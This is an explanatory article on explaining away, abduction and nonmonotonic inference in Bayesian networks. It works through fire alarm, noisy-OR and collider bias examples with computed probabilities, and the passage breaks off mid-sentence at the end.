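# Explaining away and abduction in probabilistic reasoning systems

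## Causes, effects and the direction of inference

Explaining away can occur when an observation has more than one possible cause. If either of two causes could have produced the observation, learning that one of them occurred usually lowers the probability of the other. A wet pavement makes it more likely both that it rained and that the sprinkler was on. If a neighbour then mentions having run the sprinkler, rain becomes less likely again, although sprinklers don't prevent rain. Doctors, mechanics and detectives routinely make this kind of adjustment, and programs that diagnose diseases or faults need a way to make it too.

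Explaining away is closely related to abduction and nonmonotonic inference. Abduction is inference from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it. In nonmonotonic inference, adding a premise can force a reasoner to withdraw an earlier conclusion. All three matter in diagnosis because most practical knowledge runs from cause to effect (a fire sets off an alarm), whereas a person who hears the alarm knows the effect and wants to find the cause.

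The geneticist Sewall Wright was using networks of arrows to represent causes and effects as early as 1921, but they were not used in automated reasoning until much later. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, writes that such networks became popular in expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge, because they could combine inference from causes to effects with inference from effects to causes. The expert systems of the late 1970s could not combine the two.

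### Probability, forwards and backwards

A probability measures how strongly someone believes a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. The prior probability of a hypothesis H is its probability before the evidence E is known, and the posterior is its probability afterward. The posterior is the conditional probability of H given E, written P(H | E), which equals P(H and E) divided by P(E).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) works through a case with death rates. Of roughly 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, about 2.4 million died during the year, so the prior probability that a randomly chosen one of them, J. Doe, died is 2.4/275, or 0.0087. Now suppose Doe was 75 or older. About 16.6 million Americans were, and 1.36 million of those died, which gives a posterior of 1.36/16.6, or 0.082. The conditional probability in the other direction is a different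 number altogether. Of the people who died, 1.36 million out of 2.4 million were 75 or older, so the probability of being that old given death is 0.57. Statisticians call this reversed quantity, P(E | H), the likelihood of the hypothesis. Bayes' rule turns one into the other:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

With Doe's numbers, 0.57 × 0.0087 / 0.060 gives 0.082 again.

Odds often make the arithmetic easier. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance. Doe's prior odds of having died are 2.4 to 272.6, or about 1 to 114. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Of those who died, 57% were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who survived, so the ratio is about 10. Multiplying the prior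 odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of about 1 to 11, which correspond to the same probability as before, 0.082.

The same multiplication compares two rival hypotheses. In the murder mystery in *bayes rule odds form*, a short tutorial, Miss Scarlet is initially twice as likely as Professor Plum to be the killer. The weapon is a lead pipe, which Plum would choose about 60% of the time and Scarlet about 6%. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 2 by the likelihood ratio of 10 to 1 gives odds of 5 to 1 that the killer is Plum rather than Scarlet. The example assumes that only one of them did it, whereas an alarm or a fever can have more than one cause at once.

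Bayes' rule is important for causal questions because the probability of an effect given its cause is usually far easier to estimate than the probability of the cause given the effect. *8.1 Probability*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of an electrician who installed a light switch years ago. The electrician cannot know whether the switch is broken today, but can describe exactly how a working, shorted or upside-down switch behaves. Similarly, in medicine, the probability of a symptom given a disease tends to be stable from place to place, while the probability of the disease given the symptom depends on how common the disease is in a particular clinic.

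A reasoner has to condition on everything observed, because leaving something out can make the answer badly wrong. The same textbook section gives the example of a bird, which flies with probability 0.8, and an emu, which is certainly a bird but flies with probability 0.001. Someone who knows that the animal is an emu and still reports 0.8 has made a mistake, even though 0.8 is correct for birds in general. Further evidence can therefore lower a probability as well as raise it, without contradiction.

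The probabilities of individual propositions do not determine the probability of their combination. On one toss of a fair coin, heads and tails each have probability 0.5. The combination "heads and tails" has probability 0, but "heads and heads" has probability 0.5. To answer every probability question about a set of propositions, a system needs their joint distribution, which assigns a probability to each combination of truth values.

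### A fire alarm as a Bayesian network

Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, points out that a full joint distribution table for n true-or-false propositions has 2ⁿ entries, and that nobody stores knowledge that way. People find it hard to judge the probability of a long conjunction. Bayesian networks exploit the fact that people do much better with a few closely related propositions, and better still at judging whether one thing bears on another at all.

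A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles. Each node is a variable, with arrows coming in from its parents, the variables that directly influence it. Each node also has a table giving the probability of its values for every combination of its parents' values; if it has no parents, the table is just a prior. Poole (1993), in *Probabilistic Horn abduction and Bayesian networks*, uses a small network about a fire alarm, and *9.3 Belief Networks*, from Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artint.info, describes the scenario. A diagnostic program has to infer whether there is a fire in a building and whether someone has tampered with the alarm. Fire and tampering can each affect the alarm, and fire can also produce smoke. If the alarm sounds, people tend to leave, and an observer called Sam may report that they are leaving, though Sam sometimes fails to report it when they are and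 sometimes reports it when they aren't.

| Variable | Parents | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | none | 0.01 |
| Tampering | none | 0.02 |
| Alarm | fire, tampering | 0.5 given both; 0.99 given fire alone; 0.85 given tampering alone; 0.0001 given neither |
| Smoke | fire | 0.9 with fire; 0.01 without |
| Leaving | alarm | 0.88 with the alarm; 0.001 without |
| Report | leaving | 0.75 if people are leaving; 0.01 if not |

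The alarm is less likely to sound when there is both a fire and tampering (0.5) than when there is only one of them. This is presumably because tampering sometimes sets the alarm off and sometimes disables it, so a tampered alarm is unreliable in a real fire. No arrow runs from smoke to alarm because the alarm responds to the fire's heat, not to smoke.

The joint distribution is the product of the tables:

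P(tampering, fire, alarm, smoke, leaving, report) = P(tampering) × P(fire) × P(alarm | fire, tampering) × P(smoke | fire) × P(leaving | alarm) × P(report | leaving)

This is the network's factorisation. Ignoring the variables "leaving" and "report", the combination "tampering, no fire, alarm, no smoke" has probability 0.02 × 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.99, or about 0.017. Even in this small network, the six tables hold only twelve numbers, whereas a full joint table has 64 entries, 63 of them free to vary.

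The saving depends on a set of independence assumptions, which the missing arrows represent. Given its parents, each variable is independent of every variable that is not among its descendants. Once we know whether there is a fire, for instance, learning the state of the alarm doesn't change the probability of smoke. No arrow joins fire and tampering either, so tampering is equally likely in the network whether or not there is a fire. An arsonist who disables alarms first would violate that assumption, and the modeller would then have to add an arrow between the two or a new variable that influences both.

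### Chains, common causes and common effects

Three variables joined by two arrows can form three patterns, and Poole and Mackworth (2010), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 6.3*, find all of them in the fire alarm network. In two of these patterns, the outer variables are related, but knowing the middle variable makes the outer two independent. Alarm → leaving → report is a chain. The alarm affects Sam's report only by making people leave, so someone who already knows whether people are leaving learns nothing more about the report from the alarm. Alarm ← fire → smoke is a common cause. Alarm and smoke are related because each is a sign of fire, so someone who already knows whether there is a fire learns nothing more about one from the other.

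In the network fire → alarm ← tampering, the alarm is a common effect, also called a collider. Fire and tampering are initially independent but become dependent when someone learns whether the alarm has sounded.

Hearing an alarm creates no physical connection between a fire and a vandal. It changes what a person can infer about one from the other, because it rules out some combinations of causes. Pearl's 1986 paper describes coins wired to a detector that goes off if any of them lands heads. Suppose there are two coins, tossed in separate rooms. Before the detector goes off, looking at one coin doesn't help anyone guess the other. After it goes off, two tails are impossible, so anyone who sees that the first coin is tails knows that the second is heads. The fire alarm works the same way, except that the excluded combination is very improbable rather than impossible. An alarm with neither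 fire nor tampering is so rare (0.0001) that when the alarm sounds, at least one of the causes is almost certainly present. Evidence about one therefore bears on the other, in a direction and with a strength that depend on the rest of the alarm's table.

Observing any descendant of the common effect can have the same influence, as Pearl notes. A report from Sam that people are leaving is enough to make fire and tampering dependent, even without direct evidence of the alarm. The report is weaker evidence, because Sam is fallible and people sometimes leave for other reasons, but it still bears on whether the alarm sounded.

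The common effect also distinguishes arrows from associations. Fire is associated with the alarm, and the alarm with tampering, but fire is not associated with tampering. Two arrows pointing into the alarm can represent this pattern. Pearl observes that a graph with undirected links cannot, because connection along such links is transitive.

The coins also show why networks work best when their arrows follow causation. A modeller can list the variables in any order and choose each one's parents from those earlier in the list. If the coins come first and the detector last, each coin needs only an arrow to the detector. If the detector comes first, the coins are no longer independent given the detector, so every variable ends up connected to every other. Both networks describe the same distribution, but the causal one has fewer arrows and is easier for a person to fill in.

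Inference in a causal network can run from effects to causes as well as from causes to effects. *8.3 Belief Networks*, a section of the textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, describes this reasoning as abducing to causes and then predicting from them. Someone who smells smoke can infer a fire, and from the fire predict an alarm. An intervention, unlike an observation, changes only what lies downstream of it. In the textbook's example, pollen depends on the season and causes hay fever, so seeing a lot of pollen is evidence about the season. Releasing pollen artificially will make people sneeze but provides no evidence about the season.

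### Rules, facts and entailment

Logic offers another way to write down what causes what. The simplest useful language consists of definite clauses, which artint.info's *5.3 Propositional Definite Clauses* describes as statements of the form "h if a₁ and … and aₘ". The part before "if" is the head and the rest is the body. A clause with a body is a rule, and a clause without one is a fact. With ← for "if" and ∧ for "and", a small program about the alarm might read:

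```
alarm ← fire ∧ heat_trips_alarm
leaving ← alarm ∧ people_react
fire
heat_trips_alarm
```

A set of clauses entails a statement if the statement is true in every situation in which all the clauses are true. This program entails `alarm`, because both conditions in the body of the first rule are facts. It does not entail `leaving`, because it does not establish whether people react, but it would if `people_react` were added as a fact. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, works backwards from a query. Given the query `leaving`, it looks for a rule with `leaving` as its head, then tries to establish each condition in the body, and continues until it reaches facts or runs out of rules.

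Clauses can also contain variables, which in Prolog begin with a capital letter. Poole's version of the network includes the rule

```
smoke(Sm) ← fire(Fi) ∧ c_smoke(Sm, Fi)
```

where `Sm` and `Fi` each stand for yes or no. Putting yes for `Sm` and no for `Fi` gives the case of smoke without fire. The atom `c_smoke(yes, no)` then stands for whatever produces smoke when nothing is burning, and Poole gives it the probability 0.01 from the table. The rule itself stays certain, and all the uncertainty sits in atoms like this one.

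A rule can hold in nearly every case without the corresponding conditional probability being close to 1, so it should not be read as a claim that this probability is high. In a region where birds are rare, "if it is a bird, it flies" holds for nearly every animal because nearly all of them are not birds. "If it is a bird, it does not fly" holds for nearly every animal for the same reason. Both implications have a high probability, but the conditional probabilities of flying and not flying given a bird must add up to 1, so they cannot both be close to 1.

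### Deduction, abduction and nonmonotonic inference

Suppose that a fire sets off an alarm if the heat trips it. Given that there is a fire and that the heat trips the alarm, we can deduce that the alarm sounds. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true, and no additional fact can undo it. Abduction goes from the sounding alarm to the fire, because a fire would explain the sound. The conclusion is not guaranteed, since tampering would also explain it. Whether an inference is nonmonotonic depends on what happens when premises are added, not on whether the reasoning runs from cause to effect or from effect to cause. Someone who hears the alarm may conclude that there is a fire, then withdraw that conclusion after learning that a technician has been tampering with the wiring, while still believing that the alarm sounded. *Non-monotonic inference* (Encyclopedia of Language and Linguistics,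 2005) notes that new information can lead to the withdrawal of a conclusion even when all the original premises remain.

The categories overlap, since abduction is itself nonmonotonic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of Tim and Harry, who ended their friendship after a terrible row but are then seen jogging together. The best explanation seems to be that they have made up, but it may no longer be the best if it turns out that they are former business partners who still have money matters to discuss. A conclusion can also be nonmonotonic without explaining anything, such as the conclusion that a bird flies, which has to be withdrawn if the bird is an emu. Explaining away requires a second cause that competes with the first, and it changes probabilities by degrees. Learning about the technician can make a fire less probable even if no one had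 accepted that there was a fire.

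## When learning one cause lowers belief in another

Let A and B be two possible causes of an effect E. B explains A away when

P(A | E, B) < P(A | E)

Explaining away makes A less probable than it was given the effect alone, but A can still be more probable than its prior probability.

Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, use the term for a pattern in which confirming one cause "reduces the need to invoke alternative causes". They treat cases where confirming one cause increases belief in another separately. Some recent authors use the term more loosely. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) applies it to any two unrelated causes that become correlated once someone observes their common effect, and *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) has a similar definition. Read literally, both definitions also include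 the opposite pattern. The narrower definition is more useful because a diagnostician usually wants to know the direction of the change.

### The fire alarm in numbers

If the alarm in the fire alarm network sounds, we can update the probabilities of fire and tampering by multiplying the prior of each combination of causes by the probability of an alarm in that case, then dividing each product by the sum of the products.

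| Fire | Tampering | Prior | Probability of alarm | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.000100 | 0.004 |
| yes | no | 0.0098 | 0.99 | 0.009702 | 0.363 |
| no | yes | 0.0198 | 0.85 | 0.016830 | 0.630 |
| no | no | 0.9702 | 0.0001 | 0.000097 | 0.004 |

The products add up to 0.0267, the overall probability of an alarm. Given an alarm, the probability of fire is 0.367, from the first two rows, and the probability of tampering is 0.633, from the first and third rows. The alarm makes both causes far more probable, and the probability that exactly one of them is present is more than 99%.

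Now someone smells smoke. The chance of smoke is 0.9 with a fire and 0.01 without one, so we multiply the two fire rows by 0.9 and the other two by 0.01, then divide each row by the new total. The probability of fire rises to 0.981, and the probability of tampering falls to 0.029. If the person had instead learned of the tampering, only the two tampering rows would remain, and the probability of fire would be 0.000100/(0.000100 + 0.016830), or 0.006.

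| What is known | Fire | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| smoke | 0.476 | 0.02 |
| alarm | 0.367 | 0.633 |
| alarm and smoke | 0.981 | 0.029 |
| alarm but no smoke | 0.055 | 0.940 |
| alarm and tampering | 0.006 | 1 |
| alarm and fire | 1 | 0.010 |

Smoke alone leaves the probability of tampering at its prior of 0.02, according to artint.info. If the alarm has also sounded, smoke makes tampering about 22 times less probable than it would be given the alarm alone.

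Smoke doesn't prove that there is a fire, so this case goes slightly beyond the definition, in which B is known for certain. Given the alarm, tampering has probability 0.010 if there is a fire and 0.994 if there isn't. Given both the alarm and the smoke, fire has probability 0.981, so tampering has probability 0.981 × 0.010 + 0.019 × 0.994, or 0.029. If B explains A away, then any evidence that raises the probability of B, and bears on A only through B, lowers the probability of A. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 2013, dating from 1993) defines explaining away in this broader form, in which one cause becomes more probable rather than certain.

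### A test for the direction of the change

Whether learning about one cause lowers belief in another depends on the effect's probability table. For an effect E with possible causes A and B, P(A | E) is a weighted average of P(A | E, B) and P(A | E, not B). Learning B therefore lowers the probability of A exactly when P(A | E, B) is less than P(A | E, not B).

Suppose A and B are independent before anyone observes the effect. The prior odds of A are then the same with or without B. Call these odds o. By Bayes' rule in odds form:

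odds of A given E and B = o × P(E | A, B) / P(E | not A, B)

odds of A given E and not B = o × P(E | A, not B) / P(E | not A, not B)

The prior odds appear in both lines, so they cancel when we compare the two. Multiplying out the fractions leaves a test. As long as neither prior is 0 or 1 and the effect is possible both with B and without it, B explains A away exactly when

P(E | A, B) × P(E | not A, not B) < P(E | A, not B) × P(E | not A, B)

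The left side of the inequality is the chance of the effect with both causes times its chance with neither, and the right side is the product of its chances with each cause alone. For the fire alarm, the left side is 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 and the right side is 0.99 × 0.85 = 0.8415. The inequality is symmetric in A and B, so if tampering explains away fire, fire also explains away tampering.

In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (2013, first published in the early 1990s), Henrion and Druzdzel observed that people had discussed explaining away informally without saying exactly when it applies. They gave this inequality as the necessary and sufficient condition. Wellman and Henrion call the underlying property product synergy. It is negative when the left side is smaller, positive when the right side is smaller, and zero when the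 two are equal.

The ratio of the two products also measures how strongly the causes compete. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) shows that the left side divided by the right side is the odds ratio between the causes given the effect, which is the odds of A with B divided by the odds of A without B. In the fire alarm network, this ratio is about 1/16,830. Once the alarm has sounded, the odds of a fire are 100 to 1 if there was no tampering and about 1 to 168 if there was.

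The priors have no influence on this ratio, although they do influence how far a probability moves. In epidemiology, the same dependence is known as collider bias, and it matters because a study that recruits only hospital patients has in effect conditioned on being in hospital. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*, write the logarithm of the effect's probability as

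log P(E | A, B) = δ₀ + δ₁A + δ₂B + δ₃AB

where A and B are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The odds ratio is then multiplied by exp(δ₃) when someone conditions on the effect. If δ₃ is zero, each cause multiplies the effect's probability by a fixed factor, whatever the other cause is doing. Suppose an effect has probability 0.01 with neither cause, 0.05 with A, 0.10 with B and 0.50 with both. Then both products are 0.005, and A and B stay independent even after the effect has occurred. So a common effect does not always make its causes dependent.

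The same multiplication applies when the causes were already related. Nguyen and colleagues note that conditioning on the effect multiplies the causes' existing odds ratio by a factor from the effect's table. If the existing ratio was 4 and the factor is 0.5, the result is 2, and learning B still makes A more probable despite the negative product synergy. In the fire alarm example, arsonists who tamper with alarms would have to raise the odds ratio between fire and tampering above 16,830 before learning of one made the other more probable once the alarm had sounded.

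### Falling below the prior

Learning of tampering lowers the probability of a fire from 0.367 to 0.006, which is below the prior of 0.01. This may seem too low, because one might expect the alarm to stop being evidence about fire once tampering accounts for it, which would return the probability to the prior.

Bayes' rule shows why it goes further. With independent causes,

P(A | E, B) = P(A) × P(E | A, B) / P(E | B)

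The denominator, P(E | B), averages the effect's probability over the cases in which A is present and absent. The fraction is below 1 exactly when P(E | A, B) is less than P(E | not A, B), that is, when adding A to B makes the effect less likely. A tampered alarm sounds with probability 0.85 if there is no fire but only 0.5 if there is one, which averages to 0.8465. Once the tampering is known, the sounding alarm therefore lowers the probability of a fire from 0.01 to 0.01 × 0.5/0.8465, or 0.0059.

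In a more typical alarm, a second cause makes the effect more likely. *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (2026) gives an example in which burglary has a prior of 0.1 and an earthquake a prior of 0.2. A burglary sets off the alarm with probability 0.9 and an earthquake with probability 0.6, independently of each other, and nothing else sets it off. The alarm raises the probability of burglary to 0.458. Learning of the earthquake then lowers it to 0.151, which is still above the prior because the alarm is more likely with both causes (0.96) than with an earthquake alone (0.6). If an earthquake were certain to set off the alarm, the probability of burglary would return to 0.1.

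### Why a noisy-OR always produces competition

The burglar alarm is a noisy-OR, a model of a common effect in which each present cause independently has some chance of producing it. The inhibitor probability, p for A and q for B, is the chance that a cause fails to produce the effect when present. A noisy-OR can also have a leak, l, the chance that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present.

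The effect is absent only if the leak and every present cause fail to produce it. Multiplying these chances of failure and subtracting from 1 gives the four entries of the table:

| Causes present | Probability of E |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 − (1 − l)pq |
| A only | 1 − (1 − l)p |
| B only | 1 − (1 − l)q |
| neither | l |

To apply the test, subtract the "both and neither" product from the product for each cause alone. Writing k for 1 − l, so that l is 1 − k, the difference is

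(1 − kp)(1 − kq) − (1 − kpq)(1 − k)

= (1 − kp − kq + k²pq) − (1 − k − kpq + k²pq)

= k(1 − p − q + pq)

= (1 − l)(1 − p)(1 − q)

Each factor is a probability, so the difference cannot be negative. It is zero only if the effect always occurs anyway (l = 1) or if one of the causes never produces it (p = 1 or q = 1). In every other case, once the effect in a noisy-OR is known to have occurred, learning that one cause is present lowers the probability of the other.

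The competition between causes can be mild. In an example on artint.info, rain makes a robot wet with probability 0.3, carrying coffee does so with probability 0.2, and other causes do so with probability 0.1. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.054, and the odds ratio between rain and coffee is 0.48. If rain and coffee each have a prior of 0.5, seeing a wet robot raises the probability of rain to 0.70. Learning that the robot has coffee lowers it only to 0.64, because carrying coffee usually doesn't make the robot wet.

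A leak lets the effect occur without either cause, which weakens the competition between them. Nguyen and colleagues adapt an example about a party of 100 people, 50 of whom ate tainted food. Ten people had caught flu beforehand, five among those who ate the food and five among those who didn't. Suppose that tainted food and flu each always cause a fever and nothing else does. Among people with a fever who avoided the food, all five have flu. Among those who ate it, 5 of 50 have flu, the same 10% as in the whole party. Now suppose that a fifth of the people with neither cause also get a fever. That adds nine people to the feverish group that avoided the food, so only 5 of its 14 members have flu. Ruling out the food now raises the probability of flu to 36% instead of 100%.

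Priors also affect how many causes to believe in. In the burglary example, both causes together make the alarm more likely than either does alone, but the probability that both occurred is only 0.096 after the alarm, because each was improbable beforehand. *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* states more generally that competition between unlikely causes allows inference to select the smallest set that accounts for the effects. Wellman and Henrion similarly use the relation between competing causes to justify Occam's razor (the preference for simpler explanations) and to narrow the search for likely diagnoses.

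### When the effect is absent

The absence of an effect is also evidence about its causes. In a noisy-OR, the chance that the effect is absent is (1 − l)pq with both causes, (1 − l)p with A alone, (1 − l)q with B alone and 1 − l with neither. Both products in the test therefore equal (1 − l)²pq, so causes that were independent beforehand remain independent once the effect is known to be absent.

Agosta (2013) illustrates this with paw prints in *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" node distributions, a property of "noisy-or" models*, a paper from 1991. Prints found in a house could come from a blue Persian or a red tabby, so evidence for one cat makes the other less likely. If a search finds no prints, both cats become less likely, but learning about the Persian then doesn't change the probability of the tabby. The robot example works the same way. If the robot is dry, the probability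 of rain falls from 0.5 to 0.41, and learning whether the robot has coffee doesn't change it further. Agosta also shows that if both causes influence a true-or-false effect, they can remain independent given its presence or given its absence, but not both.

The fire alarm is not a noisy-OR, because tampering lowers the chance that it sounds during a fire from 0.99 to 0.5, and in a noisy-OR a second cause never makes the effect less likely. When the alarm is silent, fire and tampering support each other. The chance of silence is 0.5 with both causes and 0.9999 with neither, and the product of these, 0.49995, is greater than 0.0015, the product of the chances with fire alone (0.01) and tampering alone (0.15). Silence lowers the probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.003. If someone then sees flames, it rises to 0.505, since a working alarm would almost certainly have sounded.

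### Causes that support each other

Positive product synergy often arises when causes need each other. Henrion and Druzdzel give the example of flammable material and an ignition source, which together can start a fire that produces smoke, though smoke can also have other sources. If smoke has probability 0.9 when both are present and 0.05 otherwise, the probability of smoke with both causes times its probability with neither is 0.045. This is greater than 0.0025, the product of its probabilities with each cause alone. If each cause has a prior of 0.1, observing smoke raises the probability of flammable material to 0.23. Finding an ignition source raises it again, to 0.67, because an ignition source does little to explain the smoke without something to burn.

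If smoke could come only from an ignition source and something flammable together, seeing smoke would establish both, and learning about one could not change belief in the other. If there were no smoke, learning that one was present would lower belief in the other, because an ignition source without smoke means that there was nothing flammable.

Learning one cause can also raise belief in another, even when each can produce the effect alone. Nguyen and colleagues show this with figures adapted from Joseph Berkson's 1946 work on hospital statistics. In the population, 1% of people have diabetes and 3% have cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, and the two conditions are independent. The chance of being in the hospital sample is 0.0041 with neither condition, 0.0056 with diabetes alone, 0.0045 with cholecystitis alone and 0.0093 with both. Each condition makes admission more likely,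 and having both multiplies the chance by more than the product of their separate factors. As a result, 4.9% of hospital patients with diabetes have cholecystitis, compared with 3.3% of the others. A doctor who assumed that the two causes compete would lower the probability of cholecystitis on learning that a patient has diabetes, when it should rise.

A chain of competing causes can also make one cause support another, even if every link is a noisy-OR. In another of Henrion and Druzdzel's examples, Harry starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house, which raises the probability that he has a cold from 0.08 to 0.52. The sneezing could also come from an allergy to cats, and when he sees small paw prints, which suggest a cat, the probability of a cold falls to 0.27. Then he hears a dog bark. The dog could have made the prints, which weakens the evidence for a cat and therefore for an allergy,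 so the probability of a cold rises again to about 0.45.

### An unobserved third cause

Effects usually have more causes than anyone has observed. If A and B compete whenever a third cause X is present, and also compete whenever X is absent, it seems that they should compete when nobody knows about X. Druzdzel and Henrion show that this is wrong. In their example, the probability of the effect is as follows:

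| | A and B | A only | B only | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X present | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| X absent | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| X unknown, with probability 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The bottom row is the average of the other two. With X present, the test compares 0.594 (0.99 × 0.6) with 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), so A and B compete. With X absent, it compares 0 with 0.04, so they compete again. With X unknown, it compares 0.297 (0.99 × 0.3) with 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), so A and B now support each other. This reversal occurs whenever the probability of X is between about 0.13 and 0.85, not only when it is 0.5.

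If A and B also have priors of 0.5, learning B slightly lowers the probability of A when X is known, from 0.561 to 0.553 if X is present and from 0.856 to 0.832 if X is absent. When X is unknown, learning B slightly raises the probability of A, from 0.651 to 0.664.

This happens for much the same reason as in Harry's case. B competes with X as well as with A. Given the effect, learning B lowers the probability of X from 0.70 to 0.60, which makes A more likely because A matters much more to the effect when X is absent. This indirect support through X slightly outweighs the direct competition between A and B.

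The original definition of product synergy compared the two products separately for each value of X, so it missed this effect. Druzdzel and Henrion therefore proposed a new definition that also compares across values. For values xᵢ and xⱼ, let

Dᵢⱼ = P(E | A, B, xᵢ) × P(E | not A, not B, xⱼ) − P(E | not A, B, xᵢ) × P(E | A, not B, xⱼ)

The direction of the influence is the sign of the sum of P(xᵢ) × P(xⱼ) × Dᵢⱼ over all pairs. In the example, the two entries with matching values, which the old definition compares, are −0.046 and −0.04. The mixed entries are −0.16 and +0.434. When X has probability 0.5, every pair has weight 0.25, and the sum is +0.047. Under the new definition, product synergy is negative only if no probabilities of X make this sum positive. The new definition is therefore safe to use without knowing the probabilities of X, but it does not determine the direction in cases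 like this one, where the direction depends on them.

Noisy-ORs do not have this problem. Suppose an unobserved cause X has probability x and inhibitor probability r. It fails to produce the effect with probability 1 − x(1 − r), regardless of A and B, so it adds to the leak. The new leak l′ satisfies 1 − l′ = (1 − l)(1 − x(1 − r)), and the earlier proof applies with l′ in place of l. A modeller who uses a noisy-OR can therefore leave out independent causes of this kind and still get the direction right, provided the leak accounts for them.

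### Indirect evidence of the effect

If the only evidence of the alarm is Sam's report that people are leaving, the probability of tampering rises to 0.399 and that of fire to 0.231, according to artint.info. Adding smoke raises fire to 0.964 and cuts tampering to 0.028, whereas learning that there is no smoke cuts fire to 0.029 and raises tampering to 0.501. Evidence for one cause still lowers belief in the other, but the effect is weaker than when the alarm itself is known to have sounded. The odds ratio between fire and tampering is about 1/100, compared with 1/16,830 in that case.

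A weaker signal can also change the direction of the influence. Let λ be the likelihood ratio of the indirect evidence, with the effect as the hypothesis. Sam's report has a λ of about 62. A λ of 1 means that the evidence is uninformative, and a λ below 1 means that it counts against the effect. For each combination of causes, the probability of the evidence is proportional to 1 + (λ − 1)P(E | causes). Putting these four quantities into the test, and subtracting the right side from the left, gives

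(λ − 1) × [S + (λ − 1)M]

Here M is the difference between the original two products, so its sign is the product synergy. S is P(E | A, B) + P(E | not A, not B) − P(E | A, not B) − P(E | not A, B). Druzdzel and Henrion call the sign of S additive synergy. S is positive if the two causes together raise the effect's probability by more than the sum of what each adds alone.

S dominates when the evidence favours the effect only slightly, because λ − 1 is then close to zero, and M dominates when the evidence favours it strongly. If S and M are both negative, as they are for the fire alarm, then given any evidence for the effect, learning one cause lowers belief in the other. If they differ in sign, the strength of the evidence determines whether learning one cause raises or lowers belief in the other.

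Suppose an effect has probability 0.1 with neither cause, 0.4 with either one alone and 0.8 with both. Then S is +0.1 and M is −0.08, and the direction changes at λ = 2.25. If a test result is twice as likely when the effect is present as when it is absent, learning that one cause is present slightly raises belief in the other, but if the result is ten times as likely, learning this lowers belief in the other. A diagnostic program that treated every positive test as a direct observation of the effect would wrongly lower belief in the other cause when λ is 2.

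In a noisy-OR, S and M are equal, so the expression simplifies to λ(λ − 1)M. Since M is negative, learning one cause lowers belief in the other whenever there is evidence for the effect, however weak. If there is inconclusive evidence against the effect, learning one cause slightly raises belief in the other. For example, a faulty sensor suggesting that the robot is dry counts against both rain and coffee, because each makes wetness more likely. But if we know the robot has coffee, rain would add less to its chance of being wet, so the reading counts less against rain.

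## Competing hypotheses that could both be true

Fire and tampering compete to explain an alarm, although both can happen on the same night. Much of the philosophy of science assumes that rival hypotheses are mutually exclusive, meaning that at most one can be true. On that assumption, fire and tampering would not be rivals.

*Competition for Evidential Support* (Harman, 1989) shows how hard it is to say what makes two explanations compete. In its example, a detective called Dan is investigating Albert's death. Someone may have strangled or poisoned Albert, or he may have died because his heart stopped. Dan would normally accept poisoning only if it explained the evidence better than strangling. He would not require it to explain the evidence better than heart failure, because the poison may have killed Albert by stopping his heart.

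Poisoning and strangling can be rival explanations of Albert's death without contradicting each other, since a murderer might poison him and then strangle him to make sure. Harman also considered Paul Thagard's suggestion that hypotheses compete if they are unlikely to be true together. Before the evidence is in, that describes almost any two hypotheses, so nearly every pair would count as rivals. After the evidence is in, the suggestion relies on probabilities that Harman thought people reach only by first comparing explanations. He saw more promise in asking whether one hypothesis could fill out the other. Heart failure fills out the poisoning story, whereas strangling changes it into a different one. But he could not say in general how to tell filling out from changing, and he left the problem unsolved.

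A Bayesian network can represent the difference. Poisoning and strangling are separate causes of death, while heart failure lies on the path from poison to death. Given the death, learning of the poison makes strangling less probable but doesn't lower the probability of heart failure. Harman's worry about circularity still applies to anyone who wants to derive the probabilities from explanations. It matters less for a program that already has its probability tables, although whoever drew the arrows had to decide which events belonged to the same causal chain.

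### Direct and indirect competition

Schupbach and Glass (2017) argue in *Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity* that compatible hypotheses can compete in two ways, both of which are matters of degree. Hypotheses compete directly if one makes the other less probable before anyone considers the evidence, and indirectly if accepting one weakens the support that the evidence gives the other.

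Schupbach (2019), in *Conjunctive Explanations and Inference to the Best Explanation*, uses two burglars, Moriarty and Smith, to illustrate two ways that compatible hypotheses can compete. In one version they are sworn enemies who almost never work together, so evidence that Moriarty burgled a house counts against Smith's involvement from the start. In another version they often work together but would never knowingly rob the police chief, Bob. Moriarty knows where Bob lives but not that he is the chief, while Smith knows that he is the chief but not where he lives. Either could have robbed Bob's house by mistake, but together they would probably have realised it was the chief's. So although Smith's involvement in a burglary generally makes Moriarty's more likely, it makes Moriarty's less likely in this case.

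If two causes are independent before any evidence is observed, they can compete only through that evidence. This indirect competition is called explaining away.

Schupbach and Glass measure the total competition between hypotheses H and H′, given evidence E, as

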